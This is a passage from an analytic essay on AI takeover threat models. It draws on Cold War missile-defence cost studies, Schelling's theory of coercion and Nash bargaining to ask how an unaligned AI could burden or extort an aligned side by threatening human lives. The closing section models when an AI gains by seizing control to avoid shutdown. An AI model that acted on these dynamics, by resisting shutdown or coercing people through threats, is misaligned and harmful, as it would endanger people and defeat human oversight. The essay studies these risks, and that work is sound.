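Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably fails the second condition, since interceptors would get in each other's way long before they were dense enough to block everything. In their simple model of this case, the share of missiles that gets through depends only on how many interceptors the defender fires at each one. If a quarter get through when the attacker fires ten, a quarter get through when it fires a thousand, so if both sides fire a hundred times as much, there are a hundred times as many hits. Under a protection standard that counts hits, the defender's position gets steadily worse as both sides grow.

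The burden of defending people depends on which of these cases is the closer match. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not answer this question, because they leave several forms of attack that threaten people directly, including attacks with pathogens, to future work. They also describe their models, which have only one round, as highly idealised. They expect that adding rounds would not typically change the pattern, but they have not explored this in depth.

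If defence can reach full coverage, the burden becomes a fixed amount that no longer depends on the resources the rival puts into attack. In the invasion model, five units of defence are enough against any attack.

### A fixed cost for each person

Much of the cost of protecting people might scale with population. Shelters, clean air and secure supplies cost a roughly fixed amount per person, and people need them before any attack. If output grows and the population doesn't, that cost becomes a smaller share of the economy.

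World output is currently about $120 trillion a year. Suppose, for illustration, that adequate protection costs $1,000 a year for each of the world's roughly eight billion people. The total is $8 trillion, or just under 7% of output. If output grows tenfold while the population and the cost per person stay the same, that share falls below 0.7%. Tenfold growth would take about 78 years at 3% a year, or about nine years if advanced AI pushed growth to 30%.

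Defensive spending per person might not stay fixed. Protection that relies on human labour gets more expensive as wages rise, and richer people may want more safety. A stronger rival might also make older shelters useless. Constant spending per person is most plausible for defences that reach full coverage, and least plausible for those that must be upgraded as the attacker improves.

Some of the spending would happen even without the conflict. One of Powell's settings includes both strategic and natural threats, such as bioterrorism and natural outbreaks of new diseases, and a public health system deals with both. If people would have spent $400 of the $1,000 on their health anyway, only the other $600 belongs in the defensive burden, and the initial share falls from about 7% to 4%.

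The rival can impose a standing burden without using any resources, because people need protection for as long as it could attack. The threshold *c* > *a*/*u* compares the resources the defender uses with those the attacker uses, so it offers no reassurance about this burden.

### One-off losses and slower growth

In a long competition, it matters a great deal whether the burden is a one-time loss or a lasting drag on growth. If the aligned side lost half of its resources once, a lead of 99 to 1 would become 49.5 to 1, and its share of total resources would fall from 99% to about 98%. If both sides then grew at the same rate, that share would stay constant.

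If one side's resources keep growing faster than the other's, its share of the total keeps rising. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an undated essay on the copying argument, gives the example of someone who has $100 and accidentally hands $50 of it to a competing investment firm. The firm triples its money every year, while the original owner doubles theirs. After five years, the firm has about 88% of the combined money, and its share approaches 100% over time.

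Suppose the aligned side grows more slowly than its rival by δ a year. After *t* years, its lead is

(*a* / *u*) × e<sup>−δ*t*</sup>

and the two sides are equal when *t* is the natural logarithm of *a*/*u* divided by δ. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. With a penalty of 5 percentage points a year, a lead of 99 to 1 disappears after about 92 years, in line with the roughly 90 rounds in the earlier example based on Mohseni's model. With a penalty of 50 points, it takes about nine.

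Christiano drew a similar distinction about a different handicap, that some people care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI might. He thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the potential value of the universe. In the model, they could both be right. If the human side starts with a 99-to-1 lead, halving that ratio lowers its share of the future by about one percentage point, but if the two sides start even, halving the ratio lowers the human share from half to a third.

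The growth penalty depends on a side's growth rate as well as its defensive burden, so a penalty of 5 points is different from a burden of 5%. If a side reinvests everything it doesn't spend on defence, and would otherwise grow at a rate *g*, then spending a share *b* of its income on defence slows its growth by *b* × *g*. At ordinary growth of 3% a year, a burden of 10% slows growth by only 0.3 points, and a 99-to-1 lead would last for about 1,500 years. At growth of 50% a year, the same burden would slow growth by 5 points. The penalty of 50 points corresponds roughly to a side that spends half its income on defence in an economy growing by 100% a year.

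A fixed sum per person, however, does not slow growth permanently, because it takes a smaller share of the economy as the economy grows. With an initial burden of 7% and a steady population, the aligned side's lead falls from 99 to 1 to about 92 to 1 and levels off there, so the long-run effect is no larger than that of a single 7% loss.

For the drag to last, defence spending has to grow with the economy, which happens if the rival keeps spending the same fraction of its growing wealth on attacks. But this also slows the rival's own growth, and as in a single attack, the rival gains ground only if the cost-exchange ratio *c* is above the aligned side's lead. If *c* is 50 and the lead is 99 to 1, the rival loses ground every year it attacks. If an unrelated disaster then halves the aligned side's wealth, the lead falls to 49.5 to 1 and the rival gains ground by attacking. Each success lowers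 the lead further and makes the next attack more advantageous. So a one-off loss is harmless only if the lead stays above *c*.

The worst case is a rival whose ordinary property can also be used as a weapon. Its machines might work productively until it turned them against people, so maintaining the threat would not slow its growth. If the human side had to keep enough protection ready to match all of these machines, its burden would be *cu*/*a* every year and would rise as the rival caught up. With *c* at 10 and 3% growth, the human side's lead would shrink by 0.3 a year and take about 300 years to fall to 10 to 1, at which point defence would take up everything the human side had. If the economy doubled every year, this would take about 13 years. Having *c* far below the threshold of 99 therefore does not protect the human side against a rival that can maintain its attacking capacity without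 slowing its growth.

### What the model leaves out

The model takes *x* as given, but the rival chooses it. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025) analyses an attacker and a defender who each divide a fixed endowment between fighting and producing something useful. In this model, the defender may spend more on conflict than the attacker, even without any special dislike of losses. The attacker may also put everything it has into the conflict, so a rival will not necessarily hold back enough to go on competing.

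A defender often has to commit its resources before the attacker chooses a target, and it usually knows more than the attacker about its own weak points. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) examines the resulting dilemma, in which putting more resources into a weak point makes it safer but may also reveal it to the attacker. An aligned side that wanted to hide its weak points might have to put more resources elsewhere, which would raise *c* above what the attack alone would require.

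With only two sides, one side's relative loss is the other's gain. Suppose instead that the aligned side has 90 units, one rival has 9 and another has 1. The small rival uses half a unit on attacks at a ratio of 20, so the aligned side loses 10 units. The small rival's share of what remains drops from 1% to about 0.6%, while the larger rival's share rises from 9% to about 10% without any effort on its part. An attack that reduces the attacker's own share can therefore still weaken the aligned side relative to a rival that held back, and several rivals might each hope that another one will attack.

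The model also assumes that the aligned side always devotes enough resources to prevent the harm from an attack, so it counts damage only as resources used for defense. In reality, the defender will sometimes fail, or decide that it can't spare enough resources for a full defense, and people will die. The measured burden leaves out those deaths, as well as the loss of the aligned AI's source of instructions if its principals are among the dead.

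The aligned side is also more passive in the model than it would be in a real conflict. It could use part of its lead to attack the rival, which might take fewer resources than defending everyone indefinitely. The rival may gain more from threatening people than from attacking them, because a successful threat uses very few of its resources. In that case, *x* would be close to zero however much the human side gave up.

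Finally, the results depend heavily on *c*, which is an input to the model. The 3-to-1 rule comes from land battles between armies, and the other values here are made up. Better figures have to come from actual attempts to protect populations.

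## What protecting populations has cost

The values of the cost-exchange ratio *c* used so far were invented, but real attempts to protect populations give some better ones. In the 1960s, American planners calculated what the United States would have to spend to keep a given share of its people alive while the Soviet Union kept adding weapons. More recently, air defence crews have had to shoot down cheap drones with expensive missiles. Both cases are only analogies for a conflict with an unaligned AI, since the attackers were states with people of their own to protect.

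### Everyone, a working society, or the species

The ratio depends heavily on whether the defender is trying to save everyone, keep society working, or keep enough people alive for the species to continue. Most countries could probably go on functioning after an attack that killed 1% of the world's eight billion people, but 80 million people would be dead. If the attack killed 99%, the 80 million survivors could still carry on the species, though very little of today's society would remain.

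Saving people and saving a working society can also take different measures. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a study for the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, estimated that if 400 Soviet missiles hit American cities, about 30% of the population and 37% of industry would survive. A national programme of fallout shelters would raise the surviving population to 52% but would not protect industry, so more survivors would have to live on the same remaining industry.

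An aligned AI that serves a whole population has to aim for something close to the strictest standard, because saving only a small part of that population would fail nearly everyone it serves.

### RAND's study of extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its work on national security, has examined the weakest standard. For its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could plausibly do so through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They analyzed these three scenarios in writing, without opposing players, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls them wargames.

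In a RAND study, researchers concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. According to The Sociable, they thought it could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it enough access to critical systems and enough power to make decisions. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause extinction and pandemics a bigger threat. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who worked on the study, describes extinction by AI as possible but extremely difficult. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

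Extinction is hard to cause because there are so many people and they live almost everywhere. The attacker faces the weakest-link problem, since it would have to reach every group that could rebuild a population. Reaching the last scattered groups would probably take far more effort per person than killing people in large cities, so *c* is likely to be low under this standard.

The study has little bearing on the stricter standards. The researchers judged nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction partly because they thought some people would probably survive a single nuclear winter, a long global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, but billions could still die. Even without extinction, a rival competing for influence would gain if the aligned side had to use most of its resources to keep people alive. The study gives no value for *c* because it examined what was feasible, not what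 attack and defence would cost.

The conclusion could also go out of date, because the researchers assumed that robots needed much more development before they could do some of the physical work. An AI with better machines would face fewer obstacles.

### Defending cities and defending silos

The closest historical parallel to the stricter standards is missile defence during the Cold War. In late 1966, Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had to decide whether to build Nike-X, a system of radars and interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he listed five possible purposes for the system and rejected one, protecting American cities against a heavy Soviet attack.

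McNamara thought a limited system might be worth building for the other purposes, which included protecting the country's own land-based missiles. It would cost about $4 billion to build and $200 million a year to run. He estimated that it might ensure that 200 to 300 of the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which sat in underground silos, would survive a heavy Soviet attack. The defence could therefore succeed even if the attack destroyed most of the force.

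A city defence that stopped four out of every five nuclear weapons would still allow a disaster. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them would be enough to kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. At that rate, about 440 would have got through a Soviet defence.

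An artificial example shows how much this affects the ratio. Suppose every interceptor stops exactly one warhead, and the two cost the same.

- A country has 200 cities, and interceptors can only protect the city where they are based. An attacker with two warheads could send both to any one city, so protecting them all takes two interceptors at each, or 400 in total. The ratio is 200.
- A country has 1,000 silos and needs 200 of its missiles to survive. It places one interceptor at each of 200 silos and keeps the choice secret. An attacker with 1,000 warheads sends one to every silo, and 200 missiles survive. The ratio is 0.2.

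The ratio is a thousand times higher for cities than for missile silos, even though the interceptors are equally good in both cases. In a conflict with an unaligned AI, the aligned side has to defend people, who are like the cities, while its rival can treat copies of itself like missiles in silos and accept losing most of them.

The comparison with silos is much weaker for the factories and power stations that the rival needs to keep its share of resources, and industry can be more exposed than people. A second study, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), estimated that an attack that left 95% of the Soviet population alive would leave 80% of Soviet industry intact, while a heavier attack that left 90% of the population alive would leave only 50% of industry. Soviet industry was concentrated in compact cities,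 while a large part of the population lived in the countryside. A rival AI with concentrated factories would also have city-like targets to defend, even if nobody lived there.

Defenders of cities can also reduce the disadvantage in the example. McNamara noted that a local defence must allocate its interceptors in advance, while the attacker can concentrate on any target. The Pentagon was therefore developing Spartan, an interceptor with a range of over 400 nautical miles. About a dozen batteries could give the whole country some coverage, and where their ranges overlapped, the defender could choose during the attack which places to protect. Powell analysed this kind of shared defence.

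### What the defender paid per Soviet dollar

The two 1964 studies estimated the cost of limiting damage to the United States in the 1970s, when it would have about 210 million people. The analysts considered measures including shelters, interceptors against missiles and bombers, and strikes on Soviet missiles before launch, and looked for the cheapest combination that would keep a given share of the population alive.

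In the January study, analysts for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering estimated that the first lives would cost far less to save than later ones. Fallout shelters costing $5.8 billion would save about 46 million people in an attack by 400 missiles, or roughly $125 per life in the dollars of the time. Adding stronger shelters in the 100 largest urban areas would cost another $16.6 billion and save about 17 million more, at roughly $1,000 each.

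The pattern was the same with interceptors. The analysts assumed that an additional reliable Soviet missile cost $25 million. Offsetting it with shelters and interceptors would cost the United States $80 million, about three times as much, if it wanted half its industry to survive. If it wanted 80% to survive, which corresponded to about 82% of the population, the cost would be $500 million, 20 times as much.

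The September study, which drew on new work by the armed services and included defences against submarines, gives the fullest figures. It measures attacks in kilopounds (thousands of pounds of missile payload). The middle column below gives total American spending, on the best mix of all measures, per dollar of Soviet spending. The last column gives the cost of cancelling one more kilopound with shelters and defences around cities, divided by what that kilopound cost the Soviet Union, which was about $5.4 million under the analysts' price formula for a typical missile.

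| Americans surviving | All measures: US dollars per Soviet dollar | City defences alone: cost of cancelling one more kilopound, relative to its price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 85% | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| 90% | not estimated | 12 |

The gap between the columns comes largely from American strikes on Soviet missiles before launch. The analysts expected only about 22% of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles to survive these strikes, even if it dispersed them as well as it could. The figures for all measures therefore assume that the Soviet Union attacks second. In one case, the Soviet Union spent $49 billion on its forces and the United States spent $54.5 billion on limiting damage. About 80% of Americans would survive if the United States struck first, but only 56% if the Soviet Union launched everything at American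 cities first. An aligned side could count on the lower ratios only if it were ready to strike first and knew where its rival's weapons were.

Hidden weapons made defense much more expensive. In one of the January calculations, the Soviet Union had 500 missiles that American forces could find and 100 that they could not, and keeping 60% of American industry intact cost $11 billion. With 250 hidden missiles, it cost $27 billion. The extra 150 missiles would have cost the Soviet Union about $3 billion, so the United States would have had to spend more than five dollars to offset each dollar spent on them. An unaligned AI might hide weapons more easily than the Soviet Union did, particularly if its ordinary machines could be used for attacks.

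The ratios changed little with the size of the contest. When the analysts doubled the Soviet forces, the American cost of keeping the same share of people alive rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.4. No gap in the defence closed over the range of forces in the study. These results fit the assumption of a constant *c* better than they fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, in which defence eventually closes every gap.

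A defence also had to cover every serious means of attack. If American cities had interceptors against missiles but not against bombers, the Soviet Union could attack them with bombers instead. Closing this gap was fairly cheap. In January the analysts put the cost of bomber defences around the same cities at 5 to 10% of the cost of the missile defences, and in September at about 20%. An AI conflict could involve more kinds of attack, including disease, and some of those gaps might cost more to close.

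The analysts also estimated what the Soviet Union would have to spend to protect its own people. It would need 2 dollars per American dollar to keep 60% of them alive, 3.2 dollars for 70% and 5.9 for 80%. Protection cost the Soviet Union more than the United States partly because the study counted only new spending, and the United States had already paid for many of its weapons. When the analysts priced both sides' forces as new and left out American defences against submarines, most of the difference disappeared. Spending 1.5 dollars per dollar of the attacker's spending would then save 78% of Americans and 67% of Soviet citizens, compared with 84% and 57% before.

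If an unaligned AI's ordinary machines doubled as weapons, it would already have paid for its weapons, so *c* could be very high even if the defences worked well.

### Why McNamara would not defend the cities

The Pentagon's figures did not settle the argument about city defence. The September study concluded that the United States could, at reasonable cost, maintain a significant capacity to limit damage to itself. Glenn Kent, the Air Force general who led the work, writes in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, that its main conclusion was that offensive systems dominated the strategic balance. The figures fit both descriptions, since keeping 70% of Americans alive would have cost less than the Soviet forces it was meant to counter but would still have left 63 million dead.

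In September 1967, McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he objected to a heavy system because the Soviets would be "strongly motivated" to add enough weapons to cancel its advantage, and he said that money was not the issue. In the 1966 memo, he had reasoned that each country needed to be able to destroy the other in retaliation, so each would restore that ability whenever the other's defences reduced it. He thought the United States could certainly do this. It had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on ways to get its missiles past Soviet defences, while he estimated that a full Soviet defence would cost $20 billion to $25 billion.

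The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disagreed. According to the U.S. State Department's summary, almost everyone in the government agreed that Nike-X could not fully defend the country against an all-out attack. The Joint Chiefs thought it was still worth the expense because it would save some lives and protect some of the forces needed for retaliation. McNamara thought the Soviet Union would add just enough weapons to overwhelm the system, so the United States would spend many billions for no real gain.

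The dispute was partly over the protection standard, since the Joint Chiefs were willing to accept partial success, and partly over whether the attacker or the defender would stop spending first. The 1964 ratios suggest that a determined defender could have kept going. With *c* at 1.2, a country twice as rich as its rival could keep 80% of its people alive and still gain ground relative to the rival, because 1.2 is less than 2. But the rival might not stop just because it was losing ground, and the United States did not want to spend without limit to find out.

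An unaligned AI could react to defences in the same way if it needed to keep its ability to threaten people. McNamara's alternative to defence would be harder to use against an AI. He could leave American cities exposed because he could threaten Soviet cities in return, and he believed that this threat would prevent an attack. If the rival has no population of its own, the aligned side would have to threaten something else the rival values. If there were no such thing, leaving people undefended would be much more dangerous.

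### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

The price gap between defense and attack has been much wider in the war in Ukraine. A Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, while the long-range drones that Russia launches in large numbers cost some tens of thousands of dollars each. At $40,000 per drone, a defender who fires one Patriot at each spends 100 times as much as the attacker. If the target is instead a ballistic missile that costs $3 million, and the defender fires two interceptors at it, the ratio is just under 3.

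Ukraine has responded partly with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If each costs $4,000 and it takes two to bring down a $40,000 drone, the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's falls to 0.2. These interceptors can make defense cheaper than attack against slow, simple targets, but they cannot catch ballistic missiles. An attacker can switch between drones and missiles, so the average ratio depends on the mix the attacker chooses.

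Prices per shot also leave out most of what a defence needs. As a rough guide, the January 1964 study's Nike-X design for 30 target areas had about 3,900 interceptors at $1.25 million each, or $4.9 billion in all. The radars and related installations cost another $12 billion, so interceptors were less than a third of the total. Interceptor drones need much simpler equipment, but their shorter range means the defender needs crews and sensors in more places. The cost of each interception could fall while the number of places to defend, *N*, rose.

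Drones are probably a better guide than nuclear missiles to some kinds of AI conflict, because factories can make them in large numbers and software can do much of the flying. The same automation would help an aligned side build and operate interceptors.

### The ratios against the threshold

The table compares some of the ratios above with the aligned side's lead, *a*/*u*. The rival gains ground only if *c* exceeds that lead. The drone ratios use the round prices given earlier and leave out radars, launchers and crews.

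| Case | *c* | Rival gains if sides are equal? | Rival gains at 9 to 1? | Rival gains at 99 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of Americans survive, all measures | 0.3 to 0.4 | No | No | No |
| 85% survive, all measures | 1.4 | Yes | No | No |
| 90% survive, city defences alone | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| One more missile, 80% of US industry survives | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patriot against a cheap drone | 100 | Yes | Yes | Just |
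| Interceptor drone against a cheap drone | 0.2 | No | No | No |

On these figures, a side with 99% of the world's resources could absorb almost any of the attacks without losing ground, while a side with half would lose ground in most of the cases.

The missile rows, however, all involve enormous losses, and a survival rate of 90% would have meant 21 million dead Americans. In the September study, analysts for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that cancelling a kilopound with city defences cost $6.7 million when 40% of the population died, $20 million when 20% died and $67 million when 10% died. Each halving of the deaths roughly tripled the cost. The analysts stopped at 10%, but if the pattern continued for two more halvings, the ratio would rise from 12 to about 110, above the threshold for a 99-to-1 lead, and 2.5% of the population, or about five million people, would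 still die.

This is a crude extrapolation from one kind of weapon and from 1960s technology, and it assumes that nothing stops an attack before it reaches the cities. A wide-area defence, or a way of finding weapons before they are used, would lower the ratio considerably. But if costs did rise in roughly this way, a very large majority could hold its share of influence if it accepted heavy casualties, but could lose ground if it tried to prevent nearly all of them.

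## Threats against people, as distinct from attacks on them

A Soviet missile attack would have killed tens of millions of Americans without giving the Soviet Union any American factories. The missiles were more useful unfired, because the threat of an attack limited what American governments dared to do. An unaligned AI competing for influence could be in a similar position. Killing people would not by itself give the AI any of the aligned side's computers or power stations, but threatening to kill them might.

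### Why a hostage is worth more alive

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes taking something by force, which requires enough strength to overcome the opponent, from making someone hand it over, which requires the power to hurt. Hurting people works only by changing what they, or those who care about them, decide to do.

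Early in his career, Genghis Khan killed the people he defeated because he thought they would always be dangerous. Later he used captives as a threat, forcing women, children and old men, among others, to march ahead of his army, where they would be the first victims if anyone resisted. Julius Caesar kept several hundred hostages from tribes in Gaul that he didn't trust. As long as the hostages were alive, he could threaten the tribes without sending an army.

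A large lead in resources protects much better against force than against threats. As Schelling wrote, "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." A side with 99% of the world's resources can stop a small rival from seizing its factories, but those resources don't make the deaths of its people any easier to accept.

Threats can also obtain things that force cannot, because some things require the opponent's cooperation. Schelling points out that we cannot lead a horse to water by force alone, because we would have to drag it. Similarly, a rival that captured a chip factory would still need people or machines that knew how to run it, while an aligned AI that gave in to a threat could keep the factory running for the rival.

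For much of history, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do great harm to the enemy's people. With nuclear weapons, two countries could devastate each other without either winning a battle. A lead in resources therefore protects people less if a rival can reach them without first getting past the aligned side's machines.

The same harm can also pressure one decision-maker and barely affect another. Churchill worried in 1940 that German bombs might make Londoners panic, but Schelling argues that the fear of a few casualties was never going to change Churchill's decisions. Similarly, an AI that served a whole country might not yield when a rival threatened one village, but an AI whose only principal lived there would be much easier to coerce.

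### What a threat needs

Schelling's account suggests that a rival AI needs four things to coerce an aligned one:

- It needs the ability to harm something the aligned side values. Schelling notes that this includes knowing what the other side treasures, which is easy to work out when the other side is an aligned AI.
- The threat has to be credible. The aligned side must think there is a real chance that the rival will carry it out.
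- The rival has to communicate its demand. If the aligned side never receives the message, or can't tell what would satisfy the rival, it can't comply.
- The rival has to give a believable assurance that complying will end the danger. People who expect to die whatever they do have no reason to give anything up.

Coercion also requires room for a bargain. Schelling writes that if hurting the other side were our greatest delight, we would simply do it. Coercion works when the threatener values what the victim can provide much more than the victim's pain, and when giving in is better for the victim than suffering the harm. A paperclip AI fits this description well because it doesn't care whether people suffer and has no reason to hurt them if it can get more by leaving them unharmed.

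The assurance is hard to give when the threatener demands something new. Schelling's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, separates threats that *deter*, which keep someone from starting something, from threats that *compel*, which make someone act. A deterrent threat can be a minefield that someone lays and then leaves alone. It needs no deadline, and each day without an explosion confirms that staying away is safe. A threat that compels needs a deadline, a clear statement of how much is enough, and some reason to believe that the threatener won't come back for more, which ordinary blackmailers also have trouble providing.

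A small unaligned AI that threatens to kill people would find it easier to demand to be left alone than to demand half of everything. Meeting the first demand would take nothing from the aligned side, but it could still matter a great deal in a long competition. In Mohseni's model, for example, monitors who held back to protect hostages would let the misaligned variants outgrow the aligned ones.

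### A threat that the majority cannot copy

Threats are one way the strategy-stealing assumption can fail. In Christiano's example, a group with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. The majority would gain very little by copying this threat because it already has 99%, and it would lose nearly everything if anyone carried one out.

The last step of the copying argument fails in this example. One hundred equal groups with the same policy still expect equal shares, but the shares no longer have to add up to one. If every group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, no division can satisfy them all, and they could all end up with nothing.

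The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, gives one way to estimate what such a threat is worth. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side is left with if bargaining fails and the threats are carried out. Call these fallbacks *d*<sub>A</sub> for the aligned side and *d*<sub>U</sub> for the unaligned one. The whole future counts as 1, and the aligned side's share in the agreement is *s*. The solution is the division that makes this product as large as possible:

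(*s* − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (1 − *s* − *d*<sub>U</sub>)

Each bracket is one side's gain from reaching an agreement. The two gains always add up to 1 − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>U</sub>, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (1 + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>U</sub>) / 2

Each side therefore gets its fallback plus half of whatever an agreement saves. The table applies the formula to four disagreement points.

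| What happens if bargaining fails | *d*<sub>A</sub> | *d*<sub>U</sub> | Aligned side's share of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no threat, and each side keeps what it has | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The rival destroys everything, including itself | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The aligned side loses everything, and the rival keeps 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Protection saves 0.8 for the aligned side, and the conflict destroys the rival | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

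In Christiano's example, the second row, the rival starts with a hundredth of the world and ends up with half of it without fighting. The third row is worse for people, and their fragility matters there. Destroying the whole world would hurt both sides, but if people are easier to destroy than machines, the rival can threaten people and expect to survive carrying out the threat.

The formula assumes that each side values every extra percentage point of the future equally. But people may care much more about having a decent future at all than about getting 99% of it instead of 50%. Suppose only the aligned side values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the future is worth half as much to it as the whole. If a failed negotiation would leave both sides with nothing, the same method gives the aligned side only a third of the future, because it is more afraid of that outcome than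 the other side is.

The even split also depends on people bargaining as one side. Suppose instead that people formed 99 groups, each able to destroy the world and each bargaining separately. With 100 parties who all get nothing if bargaining fails, the Nash solution gives each party one hundredth, so people would again get 99%. But each group would have to convince the others that it would end the world over its own share, and an AI trying to keep its principals alive can't easily do that.

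### What protection is worth if nobody attacks

In the last row of the table, the rival threatens to attack but never does. Both sides know that an attack would leave the aligned side with 0.8, and they agree on a split of 0.9 to 0.1. Without protection, the aligned side would have got 0.5, so protection raised its share by 40 percentage points without stopping any attacks. An observer who counted only the attacks stopped would conclude that the shelters were a waste.

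Protection also uses resources, leaving less for the two sides to divide. If it takes 10% of the total, the aligned side gets (0.9 + 0.8)/2, or 0.85, which is still much more than half. The rival gets 0.05, so part of the protection comes out of its share too. In this model, more protection is worthwhile as long as raising the aligned side's fallback by one point uses less than one point of the total.

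Protection makes the threat useless once the aligned side would keep at least 0.98, since the formula then gives it the 0.99 it started with. But the last few points are likely to be the most expensive, as the last few lives were in the American estimates from 1964. Those estimates measure survivors rather than shares of the future, so they can't go straight into the formula. They suggest, though, that the aligned side should spend heavily on protection but stop well short of making threats useless, which leaves the rival with some bargaining power.

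### Would the rival carry out the threat?

A rival that kills its hostages loses the protection they give it, so it may not carry out its threat, as the calculation assumes it would. Schelling illustrates this with a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where some money is hidden. His mate laughs because the captive knows that a dead man can't tell them, and the captain has to try something else.

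An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources would be in a worse position than the captain. If it killed everyone it was threatening, the aligned AIs would have no hostages left to protect and could turn the other 99% of the world's resources against it. This assumes that the aligned AIs would keep working. If they shut down when their principals die, the unaligned AI would face no retaliation, which makes its threat more believable.

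People live in many places, so the rival could also start by harming some of them and keep the rest as hostages. Schelling notes that a threat meant to compel often requires the punishment to continue until the other side acts, so the threatener must be able to keep it up. Threatening a series of towns would meet this condition much better than threatening the whole world at once.

The rival could also make its threat automatic. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, which Schelling discusses, a chemist walks past the London police unharmed because they believe he would blow himself up if they tried to arrest him. He says the explosive would not protect him without that belief. An AI might be able to bind itself more firmly than a person could, by rewriting its own program or setting up a device that it can't stop. The aligned side would still have to check that the commitment was real,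 and a rival that let its opponents inspect its programs might also show them how to defeat it.

A threat doesn't have to be very credible to be worth something. Suppose both sides think there is a probability *q* that the rival would destroy everything after a refusal, and that otherwise both keep what they have. The average fallbacks are then 0.99(1 − *q*) and 0.01(1 − *q*), and the formula gives the aligned side

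*s* = 0.99 − 0.49*q*

If the rival has a 10% chance of carrying out its threat, the aligned side gets about 94%. The rival's share rises from 1% to about 6%, even though both sides think it would probably back down. This assumes that the aligned side bargains over each threat on its merits. A settled policy of refusing such demands would change the result.

Giving in also makes the next threat stronger. A rival that had received half of the world's resources could use them to build machines that would survive a conflict. That would raise its fallback and could move the aligned side from the second row of the table towards the third. An aligned AI would have to consider this when deciding whether to believe a promise that one concession would be enough.

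### Threatening the rival in return

The aligned side might make a threat of its own. Schelling observes that a driver can make others give way by threatening a collision, but that this "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". Like the unmanned vehicle, a paperclip AI has nobody inside who could be hurt.

The rival does want paperclips, however, so the aligned side could threaten to destroy the machines that make them. But a small rival has little to lose. In the table's first row, the aligned side gets 0.99. If it could destroy the rival without suffering any damage, the rival's fallback would fall from 0.01 to zero, but the aligned side's share would rise only to 0.995. A rival that had already extorted half of the future would have much more to lose, so a threat against it would be more effective.

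An AI that cared only about preserving its first computer would be easier to threaten. But people would have to know about that goal, and an unaligned AI has good reason to hide what it values. The aligned side can't hide that it values human lives, and companies make this even clearer when they publish the principles they train their models on.

Retaliation also doesn't undo the harm. Schelling notes that a hundred million deaths in the attacking country would not stop an attack already under way. The threat of retaliation helps only if it changes what the rival decides beforehand.

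### Would it turn on people at all?

An unaligned AI might have no reason to threaten or attack anyone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyzes when an AI would gain by seizing control from people who might shut it down. In its model, the AI earns one unit of reward in each period it keeps running, and people shut it down with probability *p* per period. The AI values a reward one period from now at a fraction γ of the same reward today, so an AI with γ close to 1 is very patient.

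If the AI cooperates, its expected reward is

1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

If it takes control at once, it pays a one-time cost *C*, and after that period it runs forever without any risk of shutdown. Its reward is

γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 units and taking control is worth 99 minus its cost, so the AI gains by taking control if the cost is below about 49 units. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9, would accept a cost of only about 3.7 units, even with a 10% risk of shutdown. With γ at 0.5, the AI prefers to cooperate even if taking control has no cost and the risk of shutdown is 50%.

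Saklakov concludes from this that stable peace is possible only if the AI would be worse off fighting. If it would lose nothing by fighting, people who know this will try to shut it down first. Saklakov also argues that nearly any misaligned AI would try to remove the risk of shutdown, though the thresholds in the same paper show that it may not if it is impatient or would lose enough by trying.

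The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look far too attractive for a rival with 1% of the world's resources. Suppose instead that a takeover can fail and leave the AI with nothing, and that fighting has no cost. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, the AI gains by fighting only if its chance of success is above about 51%. That threshold falls to about 9% if the risk of shutdown is 10%, and to about 2% if the risk is 50%. An AI that expects its opponents to shut it down soon has little to lose, so it would fight even with a small chance of success. A plan to shut down every unaligned AI could therefore provoke the attacks it was meant to prevent.

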